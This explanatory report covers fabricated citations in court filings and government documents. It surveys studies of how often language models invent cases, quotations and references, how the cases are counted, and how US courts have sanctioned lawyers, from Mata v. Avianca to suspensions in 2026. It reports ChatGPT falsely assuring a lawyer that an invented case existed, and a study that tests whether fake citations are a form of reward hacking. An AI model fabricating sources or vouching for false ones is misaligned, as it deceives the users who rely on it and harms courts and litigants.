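# Fabricated citations in government and legal documents and how institutions respond

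## What fabricated citations are and how the cases are counted

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, study or other source that does not exist. Since 2023, such references have appeared in court filings, expert testimony, judges' orders, consultants' reports and government policy documents. The suspected source is usually a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can produce false content, which researchers call hallucination, in the same form as true content. Courts and agencies have responded with fines, suspensions, rules on disclosure and checking, exclusion of evidence, refunds and the withdrawal of documents. It is hard to establish whether any of these measures prevents further fabrications, partly because nobody has a full count of the cases and partly because a court can seldom prove that an AI system wrote a text submitted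 to it.

A citation can also be wrong when its source is real. A misattributed citation gives a real source the wrong author, title, journal, court or quotation. An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not support the writer's claim. These errors take different amounts of work to catch. An existence check, which tests whether a source exists under the name and reference given, often needs only a database search, while a support check requires reading the source.

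### A false citation taken apart

For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had ChatGPT models draft court documents, then looked up every case the drafts cited. One draft cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

The citation begins with the case name. "In re" means "in the matter of", and US courts use it for proceedings without the usual two opposing parties. Disputes over grand jury subpoenas often have exactly this title. The next part shows where the decision should be printed. 995 is the volume, F.2d is the second series of the Federal Reporter (the books that print federal appeals court decisions), and 348 is the page where the decision should begin. The "pincite", 352–53, gives the pages with the passage the writer relies on. The brackets contain the year and the court, here the Court of Appeals for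 the Second Circuit in New York.

Each part of the citation is plausible and consistent with the others. The Federal Reporter publishes federal appeals court decisions. The year fits the volume, because *Aves v. Shah*, a real 1993 decision, appears two volumes later, at 997 F.2d 762. The pincite is a few pages after the case's supposed first page, where a court might well reach its reasoning. But page 348 of volume 995 belongs to another case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, and a reader would have to look up the volume to find that out.

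Liu and colleagues derived five types of error from real filings. The same types occur in references to studies, which matter more in government and consultancy reports. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded several of these errors in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, when they asked models to supply missing references for medical papers.

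| Type of error | Legal example | Counterpart in a reference to a study |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A title that matches no paper |
| Case name mismatch | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A real title with another paper's identifier, or with invented co-authors |
| Incorrect pincite | Page 511 in place of page 514 (an error the researchers planted) | A wrong volume, issue or page |
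| Verbatim misquote | Words in quotation marks that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | A quotation the study does not contain |
| Content misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin* cited for a point about pleading defamation that it does not address | A finding the study does not report |

The first type in the table is a fabricated citation and the last is an unsupported one. The three between them are mostly misattributions, although a name mismatch counts as fabrication if no case of that name exists. In the medical test, one model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Wrong author lists were more common. When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time but the author list right only 51.7% of the time. They typically kept the true first author and made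 up the rest. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the papers supported the passages, so their figures do not cover unsupported citations.

### Why language models invent references

A language model writes by predicting likely text from patterns in its training data. Citations follow highly regular patterns, so a model trained on many of them can produce one in the correct form, with a volume number that fits the year, without having retained the particular case a user needs.

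That explains how a model can invent a citation, but not why it does so instead of leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2025 that training and evaluation reward guessing, according to the summary in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right will score an average of a tenth of a point by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Under that scoring, it should always guess. In a legal brief, a wrong guess is worse than a blank, because a blank means another search for the lawyer, while a wrong guess may reach a judge.

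Demir used a test that shows a model a passage from a court opinion and asks which of several listed holdings (a court's rulings on a point of law) the cited case stands for. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the right holding and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models running on low reasoning settings, so the range probably doesn't reflect how the best models perform, but many people use such models.

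The task is much harder without options to choose from. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models, none newer than 2025, to recall from memory the authorities that real US opinions had cited. The best scored 6.80 out of 100. When the models failed, all but one gave a specific case or citation more than 94% of the time instead of expressing doubt. The score is not a fabrication rate, because a real and relevant case counts as a miss if the original court did not cite it. Explicitly instructing the models to admit uncertainty reduced some of the confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate.

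The wording of the request also affects how often models fabricate citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods in advance, then put 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some were raw text predictors, and others had been post-trained, meaning trained further to act as assistants. Under a neutral prompt, 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation. This rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. A third prompt, which asked for a long answer but did not mention sources, produced a rate of 45%, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

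These rates are high by design, since a third of the questions had no correct citation. The size of the effect also depends on how the citations were checked. The rise was from 32% to 57% before a correction for fakes that the first automatic check had passed as real. Most of the raw models instead fabricated less when asked for sources, though one added later did not. Naboulsi considers the result consistent with models having learned that citing sources wins approval whether or not the sources exist, but does not claim to have proved this, because plain instruction-following could produce the same pattern. The study included no closed commercial models.

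The finding is troubling for legal work because asking for a brief nearly always means asking for citations. One of the Princeton drafting prompts includes the sentence "Cite relevant cases to support the objection."

### How often models fabricate

The Princeton experiment provides the clearest measurements over time. Liu and colleagues took court filings in which hallucinations had been found and reconstructed 92 prompts that might have produced them. They gave these prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default free model at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The resulting drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in the legal databases Westlaw and CourtListener. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference.

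GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of citations wrong in this sense. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose again and was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures exclude misquotations and unsupported citations, so the true error rates are higher.

If errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations would have roughly a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated case at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a dataset paper, reports a similar pattern in open-weight models answering research-level mathematics questions. It compared 2025 and 2026 releases from the same developers, and in every pair the newer model gave more fake references per answer, largely because it cited so much more. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search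 tools available, and that the models keep citing when the tools are absent.

The Princeton series stops before the models of 2026, for which the most encouraging measurement concerns Thai statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) put 500 legal questions to 33 models without giving them any reference material, and checked every section of law they cited against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, all of which existed. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, made up one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon made up one of 3,692. The small open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did far worse, inventing 53.0% of the sections it cited. These results suggest that the leading models of late 2026 hardly ever make up a statute from memory, but they can't be assumed to apply to case law. Case law is a harder test because US courts have published millions of decisions, while a statute book is a comparatively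 short numbered list.

Fabrication appears to be much more common in medical references. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models without web search, and 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not exist. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

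Giving a model documents to search reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. An earlier evaluation of commercial legal research tools, which Demir cites, found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) found them in 8% to 20% of responses for GPT-5 with a keyword search attached, and in nearly half for a small Llama model. Those figures cover all false statements, including wrong descriptions of real cases. A lawyer who uses a specialist product therefore faces fewer invented cases but still has to read the real ones with the same care.

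### Duties that existed before AI

Courts did not need new law to act on fabricated citations. In US federal civil cases, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule binds both lawyers and self-represented litigants (people without a lawyer), and it allows courts to impose sanctions (penalties) for violations. Good faith does not excuse a signer who failed to check.

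Under the American Bar Association's model rule on candour to the court, which the states have adopted in varying forms, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and must correct one already made. A lawyer who did not know that a case was invented has not breached the ban on false statements. But once the judge or the other side raises the problem, the lawyer can no longer claim ignorance, and staying silent or giving a false explanation is a separate breach. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a draft amendment to close this gap by requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate.

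Government agencies have a looser obligation. US administrative law requires an agency to explain the rules it makes, and a court can set a rule aside if the explanation does not connect the evidence to the decision. An invented study would be weak support for such an explanation. But this duty applies to rules and other final decisions. A strategy paper, commissioned review or draft policy may have no legal effect, in which case no judge can penalise a false reference in it. Journalists and academics usually discover such references, and the remedy is left to whoever published or paid for the document.

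### How the court cases are counted

Most counts of court cases draw on *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list that the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin maintains. It covers decisions from courts and tribunals worldwide that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference. A decision must find, or at least imply, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's bare allegation is not enough, although Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, which he describes as a "judgment call". By October 2026 the list held 2,203 matters, according to Demir. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that checking whether the authority exists would miss.

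Many entries record only a warning rather than a sanction. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the court declined to punish anyone because the non-existent Wisconsin case came from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and the judge thought the mistake was inadvertent.

The evidence that AI was involved varies widely between entries. In *Lepp v. Mallett*, AI use was certain because the plaintiff had filed a "Legal Analysis Report" produced with ChatGPT. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court could locate almost none of the case law in a self-represented litigant's brief and suggested that an AI tool was the reason. The evidence is weaker still in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, where the court never determined whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin relied on his own checking program, which flagged at least two.

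In most entries, the use of AI is inferred. The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 44 of the fifty most recent entries as of late January 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found the same pattern in the database's October 2026 file, where 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified".

According to the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs*, human errors tend to be small, such as a misspelled name or a mistyped number, whereas a case that leaves no trace may well be a hallucination. This rule is sensible, but it has limits in both directions. People invented citations before language models existed, and Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 federal decision from Puerto Rico that dealt with one. They also found more than ten human errors in appeal briefs from before 2022, including "216 F.3d 659" where the volume should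 have been 276. Such an error can send the reader to an unrelated case, as a ChatGPT citation with a mismatched case name does. A failed search also proves little by itself, because free databases have gaps. CourtListener returned no result for 132 genuine citations in the Princeton test set.

Courts can often leave open where fabricated citations came from. Rule 11 requires the signer to make a reasonable inquiry, so a judge who finds six non-existent cases in a brief does not need to know which program supplied them. The uncertainty is more serious for anyone evaluating a rule specifically about AI, because no one can detect a breach of a duty to declare AI use unless the user admits it or leaves some trace.

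The database gives a minimum count of fabricated citations in court, because a case is included only if somebody notices the false reference, the court mentions it in a decision, and the decision reaches Charlotin. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point about the legal publishers' tallies. In early June 2026, Lexis had attached a warning notice to 889 US decisions that discuss suspect citations and Westlaw to 797, while Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases. If a lawyer withdraws a brief before the judge reads it, the case appears in none of the three. Neither do reports by consultants and ministries, which are outside the database's scope. The count is a less reliable measure of AI use, because a few of the entries where AI use was inferred may be human error. The rise in the total, from 912 in January 2026 to more than double that in October, also partly reflects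 closer searching by courts and contributors.

### Who files them

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn took a sample of 114 US cases from the database in October 2025, with orders from June 2023 onwards. Pfefferkorn read the orders, identified the lawyers responsible and looked up the size of their firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 50.4% were lawyers practising alone and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT. Westlaw's research tools came second, with six.

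The 90% figure for solo and small firms may partly reflect their large share of the US legal profession. Nobody can say whether they are more careless than large firms without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. The cases also include large firms, two of them with more than a thousand lawyers. Five lawyers were implicated more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days, although they may have submitted some of the later filings before a court had reacted to the earlier ones.

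Lawyers are also the smaller group. The same download contained 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants, and the balance was similar a year later, when Vaquill counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. Bar associations cannot suspend non-members, and training requirements for lawyers do not apply to self-represented litigants, who also have more difficulty checking citations. A Canadian tribunal said that verifying a case takes "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free national database of judgments. Liu and colleagues observe that the United States has no equivalent with complete coverage, so a litigant without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription may be unable to tell an invented case from one missing from the free sites.

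## Mata v. Avianca and the fines that followed

Limited access to a legal database also contributed to the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline and needed court decisions to support that.

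### How the invented cases reached the court

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed the research from the lawyers' testimony and the saved chat. The lawyer who did the research normally worked in state courts, and his firm's subscription to the research service Fastcase gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, and it replied with general statements and no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. This fits Naboulsi's later finding that models fabricate more when a prompt asks for citations.

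The researcher could not appear in that federal court, so a colleague of more than 25 years signed and submitted the filing on 1 March 2023. The colleague had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. The colleague forwarded this reply without reading it to the researcher, who read it but did not withdraw the filing.

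Castel could not find several of the cases either. On 11 and 12 April he ordered the signer to produce copies of nine decisions. The signer got an extra week by saying he was on vacation, when in fact the researcher was. On 25 April the lawyers filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written, and said they could not locate the ninth.

One of the six fabricated rulings, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three real federal appeals judges. It begins as a claim over the death of one Varghese and becomes a complaint by a different Varghese, whose airline had overbooked a flight from Bangkok. It also cites other cases that do not exist. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

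The researcher had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. On 25 May, in the first admission that ChatGPT had supplied the cases, he attached screenshots of this exchange as proof that the chatbot had reassured him. But in June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

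### What the judge punished

Castel did not treat using ChatGPT as the offence. He wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

Their later conduct mattered so much because of the rules on sanctions. If an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, after which a judge can penalise conduct that was merely unreasonable. When a judge acts without such a request, there is no grace period, and the federal appeals court covering New York requires subjective bad faith, which includes deliberately avoiding the truth. Castel noted that sloppy research alone would not have met this test.

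Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. The lawyer who signed the filing had not checked it, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about and had lied about being on vacation. The lawyer who did the research had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and not told the court. He had also described ChatGPT as a "supplement" to his research when it was the only source of his arguments.

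Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. He also ordered them to send his decision to their client and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. He did not order an apology, because he thought a compelled one would be insincere. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, so he awarded none.

### Why the standard lets fines rise

Rule 11 limits a sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by the offender or by others in a similar position. Castel considered $5,000 enough because the lawyers had clean records, were remorseful and had already received a great deal of publicity. But because a sanction can also be set to deter others, later judges can conclude that $5,000 was too little and impose larger fines if other lawyers do the same thing.

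A magistrate judge in Indiana drew that conclusion in *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*. HoosierVac's lawyer had filed three briefs that each cited a non-existent case. The judge noticed the fake case in the October 2024 brief, then checked the lawyer's other filings and found two more. The lawyer admitted using AI and said he had not known that it could invent cases.

In a February 2025 *Report and Recommendation*, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana listed earlier penalties of $2,000 to $5,000 and wrote that they "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". He did not look for bad faith, and quoted an older appeals decision that said "An empty head but a pure heart is no defense." He proposed a penalty of $15,000, or $5,000 per brief.

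Three months later, the district judge accepted the point about deterrence but set the fine at $6,000, considering the lawyer's efforts to educate himself and the harm to his reputation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, *Order on Report and Recommendation*). The fine was only $1,000 more than in *Mata*, for three briefs instead of one.

A new offence is limited evidence that earlier fines had failed, because it shows that they did not deter everybody but not how many lawyers they did deter. If one new offence were enough to show failure, every new case would justify a larger fine. The magistrate judge also took the lawyer's ignorance of hallucination as evidence that lower penalties were insufficient. But a higher fine will not deter a lawyer who has never heard of the problem, unless it gets enough publicity that he hears about it.

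### Larger sums in California and Oregon

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, involved a large team of lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. Lawyers there put the material into a brief, and nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

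The brief went to a special master, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence. He asked about two citations he could not confirm. The lawyers removed those two and sent the brief back the same day without mentioning AI. It still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), the special master found conduct "tantamount to bad faith". He struck the briefs and denied the plaintiff the evidence she had sought. He expected this to deter other lawyers, since using fake law would now mean losing the motion. The client therefore bore part of the penalty, although he called her "clearly not at fault".

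The two firms had to pay $31,100, mostly to cover costs rather than as a fine. Of this, $26,100 was for the special master's time on the problem and $5,000 went towards the defence's legal fees. The defence had put its fees for the brief and a hearing at nearly $25,000, but the special master thought full repayment unnecessary for deterrence.

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal used a different method under state law. In a lawyer's opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the fabricated quotations attributed to them. The lawyer admitted relying on AI and said he had not known that it could fabricate authority. The court replied that the press and other courts had discussed the problem for years.

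The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It started from earlier penalties for frivolous appeals, which judges had generally based on the cost to the court and which had ranged from $6,000 to $12,500 by 2013. It called the fine "conservative" because the lawyer had expressed remorse and said the conduct was unintentional. The court published the opinion as a warning to others.

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, produced a much larger total. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, the plaintiffs' first brief, in January 2025, cited two non-existent cases, and their second cited seven more. The defendants pointed out the first two in April, but the plaintiffs' next brief in May cited another six. The lead lawyer then filed amended versions that removed the fake authorities but left the legal claims without support. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an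 attempted "coverup".

Clarke fined the lead lawyer $15,500 for fifteen false citations and eight false quotations, using rates that Oregon's Court of Appeals had set nine days earlier. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, which involved a brief containing several invented cases, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) fixed the fines at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law.

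Clarke worried that lawyers might treat these fines as a cost of doing business. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote. He therefore added the defendants' legal fees, which he later set at $94,704.38. The lead lawyer owed 85%. The local lawyer, who had sponsored his appearance in Oregon and taken almost no part in the case, owed the rest. Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently.

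Nobody admitted using AI in *Couvrette*. Clarke relied on unrebutted evidence that one of the plaintiffs had probably used it to draft the briefs. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes his remark that the silence of that plaintiff and the lead lawyer "speaks volumes". The lead lawyer told the court in July 2026 that he had never used AI.

| Case | Penalty paid to the court | Costs and fees passed on | Total |
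|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | $5,000 | None | $5,000 |
| *HoosierVac* (2025) | $6,000 | None | $6,000 |
| *Lacey* (2025) | None | $31,100 | $31,100 |
| *Noland* (2025) | $10,000 | None | $10,000 |
| *Couvrette* (2025–26) | $15,500 | $94,704.38 | $110,204.38 |

The *Couvrette* total is 22 times the sum in *Mata*, but the penalty is only about three times as large. Most of the difference comes from legal fees, which a judge can award under Rule 11 only if the other side files a motion. HoosierVac's opponent asked for its costs at the hearing, but the magistrate judge refused because it had not filed one. The size of a payment therefore depends partly on who raised the problem and how much the other side spent on it.

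*Couvrette* was the largest US entry in Charlotin's database in October 2026, according to Vaquill, ahead of $85,567.75 in the Florida case *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*. A Sixth Circuit decision may rival it, but published accounts differ on the amount. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* lists $26,315.09 in fees and a $45,000 payment to the court. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* instead gives the punitive part as $15,000 for each of the two lawyers, which would bring the total to about $56,000.

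### Do the fines deter?

Most fines remain small. In the same month as Clarke's first order, the court in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) put the usual range at $1,000 to $6,000. A $6,000 fine is less than a quarter of what State Farm's lawyers reported as the cost of one short brief and a hearing.

How much a fine deters also depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance were one in twenty, a $6,000 fine would have an expected cost of $300, which may be less than the value of the time a lawyer saves by not checking. Nobody knows the real chance, but the cases suggest that fakes are easy to miss. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the false quotations only when the court raised them. In *HoosierVac*, two fake citations went unnoticed until the judge searched the lawyer's earlier briefs. In *Lacey*, the invented authorities initially persuaded the special master,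 who said he had almost included them in an order.

Awarding fees gives opponents a reason to check for fabricated citations. The *Noland* court refused to award the other side's lawyers any money, partly because they had not reported the fake citations. By contrast, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his use of AI. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Collection was a problem in Oregon too, where the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* had not paid his $15,500 fine by June 2026 and faced a possible finding of contempt.

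This calculation assumes that lawyers knowingly take a risk. The lawyers in *Mata*, *HoosierVac* and *Noland* all said they had not known that AI could invent cases. Such claims are self-serving, and Castel rejected part of the one made to him. But if they are true, a fine can work only by making more lawyers aware that AI can invent cases.

Judges also vary the sanction according to how a lawyer responds when a fake citation is found. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts *Couvrette* with a case that ended a month earlier in the same federal district, in which a firm had filed two AI-generated citations but promptly acknowledged them and took steps that satisfied the court. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess, but it does less to make them check citations before filing, because a lawyer who expects leniency after an apology has less to fear from a mistake.

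Rodriguez (2026) surveyed Rule 11 decisions on lawyers' AI-generated citations and concluded that courts apply the rule inconsistently and that the sanctions have failed to deter. Oregon, which has both a schedule of fines and the *Couvrette* award, shows little sign of quick improvement. The Oregon Court of Appeals reported an increasing number of such filings in its *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*. The state's Supreme Court dealt with the problem for the first time in June 2026, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). Still, some of these filings may predate the fines, AI use was growing over the same period, and nobody knows how many lawyers would have filed invented cases if courts had imposed no fines.

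### Publicity as the larger penalty

The main argument in favour of modest fines is that publicity hurts a lawyer more than the fine does. Lawyers depend on the trust of clients and judges, and a published order about invented cases stays linked to their names. Castel cited the publicity when he judged that the *Mata* lawyers were unlikely to offend again. In *Lacey*, the lawyer who had used the AI tools argued that exposure was enough to stop him and his colleagues from repeating the mistake. The special master "completely" agreed, but said he also had to deter other lawyers. HoosierVac's lawyer claimed that the damage to his reputation made any fine pointless. The district judge rejected that argument, though he took the damage into account when he set the lower sum.

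This plausibly explains why a particular lawyer might not do it again, although none of the three orders quantifies lost work. It is less convincing for the profession as a whole. HoosierVac's lawyer filed his October 2024 brief 16 months after the *Mata* order and said he was unaware of the publicity. Publicity also depends on detection, as fines do, and its effect probably weakens as cases become routine. Castel called the events in *Mata* unprecedented, but many similar cases have followed. Judges are also sometimes reluctant to add to the exposure, and the special master in *Lacey* declined to name all the lawyers involved. Self-represented litigants have no professional reputation at stake.

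## Disqualification and suspension in Withers v. City of Aberdeen and LNU v. Blanche

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama refused to treat bad publicity as part of the punishment, writing that courts have traditionally not relied on the media for professional discipline. She also considered fines inadequate and removed three lawyers from the case. In June 2026, two other federal courts went further and barred lawyers from appearing before them, one for six months and the other for two years.

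### Removal from the case in Johnson v. Dunn

Lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow were defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 they filed two motions with five false citations between them. One was *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, supposedly a 2021 ruling on the timing of a deposition. The only case of that name the plaintiff or the judge could find was a 1939 decision about a traffic offence. Four days after the plaintiff's side reported the problem, the lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the citations.

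A partner had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to a colleague's drafts of two motions without checking them. The colleague proofread the drafts for grammar and typos but did not look up the cases, because he normally trusted authorities his supervisors added. He then signed and filed both motions. The head of their practice group, whose name also appeared on both, had skimmed one and not read the other. Since June 2023, the firm had required written permission for this kind of research and a full check of the results.

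Both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, which Rule 11 does not cover. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power to punish abuse, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. Although two of the three lawyers had not known that ChatGPT was used, she found that all three met this standard because none had tried to check what they were telling the court.

Manasco rejected a fine for several reasons. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Like the argument in *HoosierVac*, this leaves out the lawyers who were deterred. She also thought that fines do not reflect how seriously inventing legal authority breaches a lawyer's duty and harms the justice system. Her strongest reason was that a fine has little effect if the client learns what happened and keeps the lawyer anyway. Alabama's attorney general had told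 her through a representative that the head of the practice group was still his office's "counsel of choice". Disqualification removes the lawyer from the case even if the client objects.

She also publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, referred them to the Alabama State Bar and ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases. She decided against suspending them because a second law firm had checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the team's filings and found no other fabricated ones. She did not penalize Butler Snow because of its earlier warnings and its response. The three lawyers could continue to work elsewhere. Legal Tech News' *After Judge Boots Butler Snow Attys Over Faulty Citations* (2025) reports that they had also worked on a similar case for Maryland.

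### Both sides in Withers v. City of Aberdeen

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, was a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who sponsored that colleague's appearance and also signed them. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases cited in three briefs from late 2025, four cited by the city and two by the plaintiff.

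Neither side had noticed the other's invented cases. All four lawyers said they first learned of the problem when Aycock ordered them to explain it. They admitted that the citations came from unchecked AI output. On 8 June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case and referred them to their disciplinary bodies.

| Lawyer | Explanation | Judge's finding | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer | Drafted the brief with an AI program and did not know that AI could invent cases | Bad faith | $2,500, a two-year bar from the district and a course on AI and legal ethics |
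| City's out-of-state lawyer | Relied on an AI research tool, but the legal points were correct | Bad faith | $3,500 and a two-year bar from the district |
| Plaintiff's local lawyer | Did not check the citations or know about the AI use | Negligence | $1,000 |
| City's local lawyer | Had let the colleague sign for him without showing him the filings | Negligence | $1,000 |

Aycock did not believe the plaintiff's lawyer, who claimed ignorance. By then the federal appeals court above her had ruled that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been. The city's lawyer could not claim ignorance, because her firm's policy required lawyers to check the tool's output and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had included AI. She had also told the judge that the tool's designers built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi,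 but she changed this account when the judge expressed concern.

As at Butler Snow, a written policy had not prevented the error. A policy that tells lawyers to check citations has the same weakness as the court's own rule, because both rely on hurried lawyers to follow them.

All four lawyers apologised at a hearing on 20 January 2026. In March, the plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer filed two documents containing non-existent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. Aycock concluded that the January apology had not been sincere, but said she could not consider this later conduct when setting the penalty. The lawyer made these filings before she received the two-year bar, so they are evidence that being caught and apologising publicly did not stop her, but they cannot show whether a suspension would have. The bar applies only in northern Mississippi,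 and the lawyer is licensed in Louisiana.

### Suspension in LNU v. Blanche

*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) was a family's asylum case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The family's opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. The reply brief cited two more real decisions on points that neither discusses.

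The government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases. One of the family's lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing, and his colleague then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The names are similar to those of the invented cases, but the volume and page numbers differ and neither decision supports the argument.

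At the hearing, the judges asked whether AI had produced the errors. The lawyer who appeared denied any AI use three times, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". He also said that a law graduate without a licence had written the briefs, and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them. Both lawyers later accepted that AI was probably the source of the errors, although they said their firm prohibited its use.

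The judges found invented cases in two of the firm's other briefs, and one of those briefs cited "Eduardo v. Garland" again, with the same volume and page. After the judges threatened discipline, the lawyer responsible filed a correction in that case but described the false citations only as "errors", without disclosing that the cases had never existed.

On 3 June 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must include a sworn statement in each filing saying whether anyone used AI and, if so, which tool. The statement must also certify that the signer has reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority. The court sent its order to the State Bar of California for possible further discipline.

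### Why checking existence is not enough

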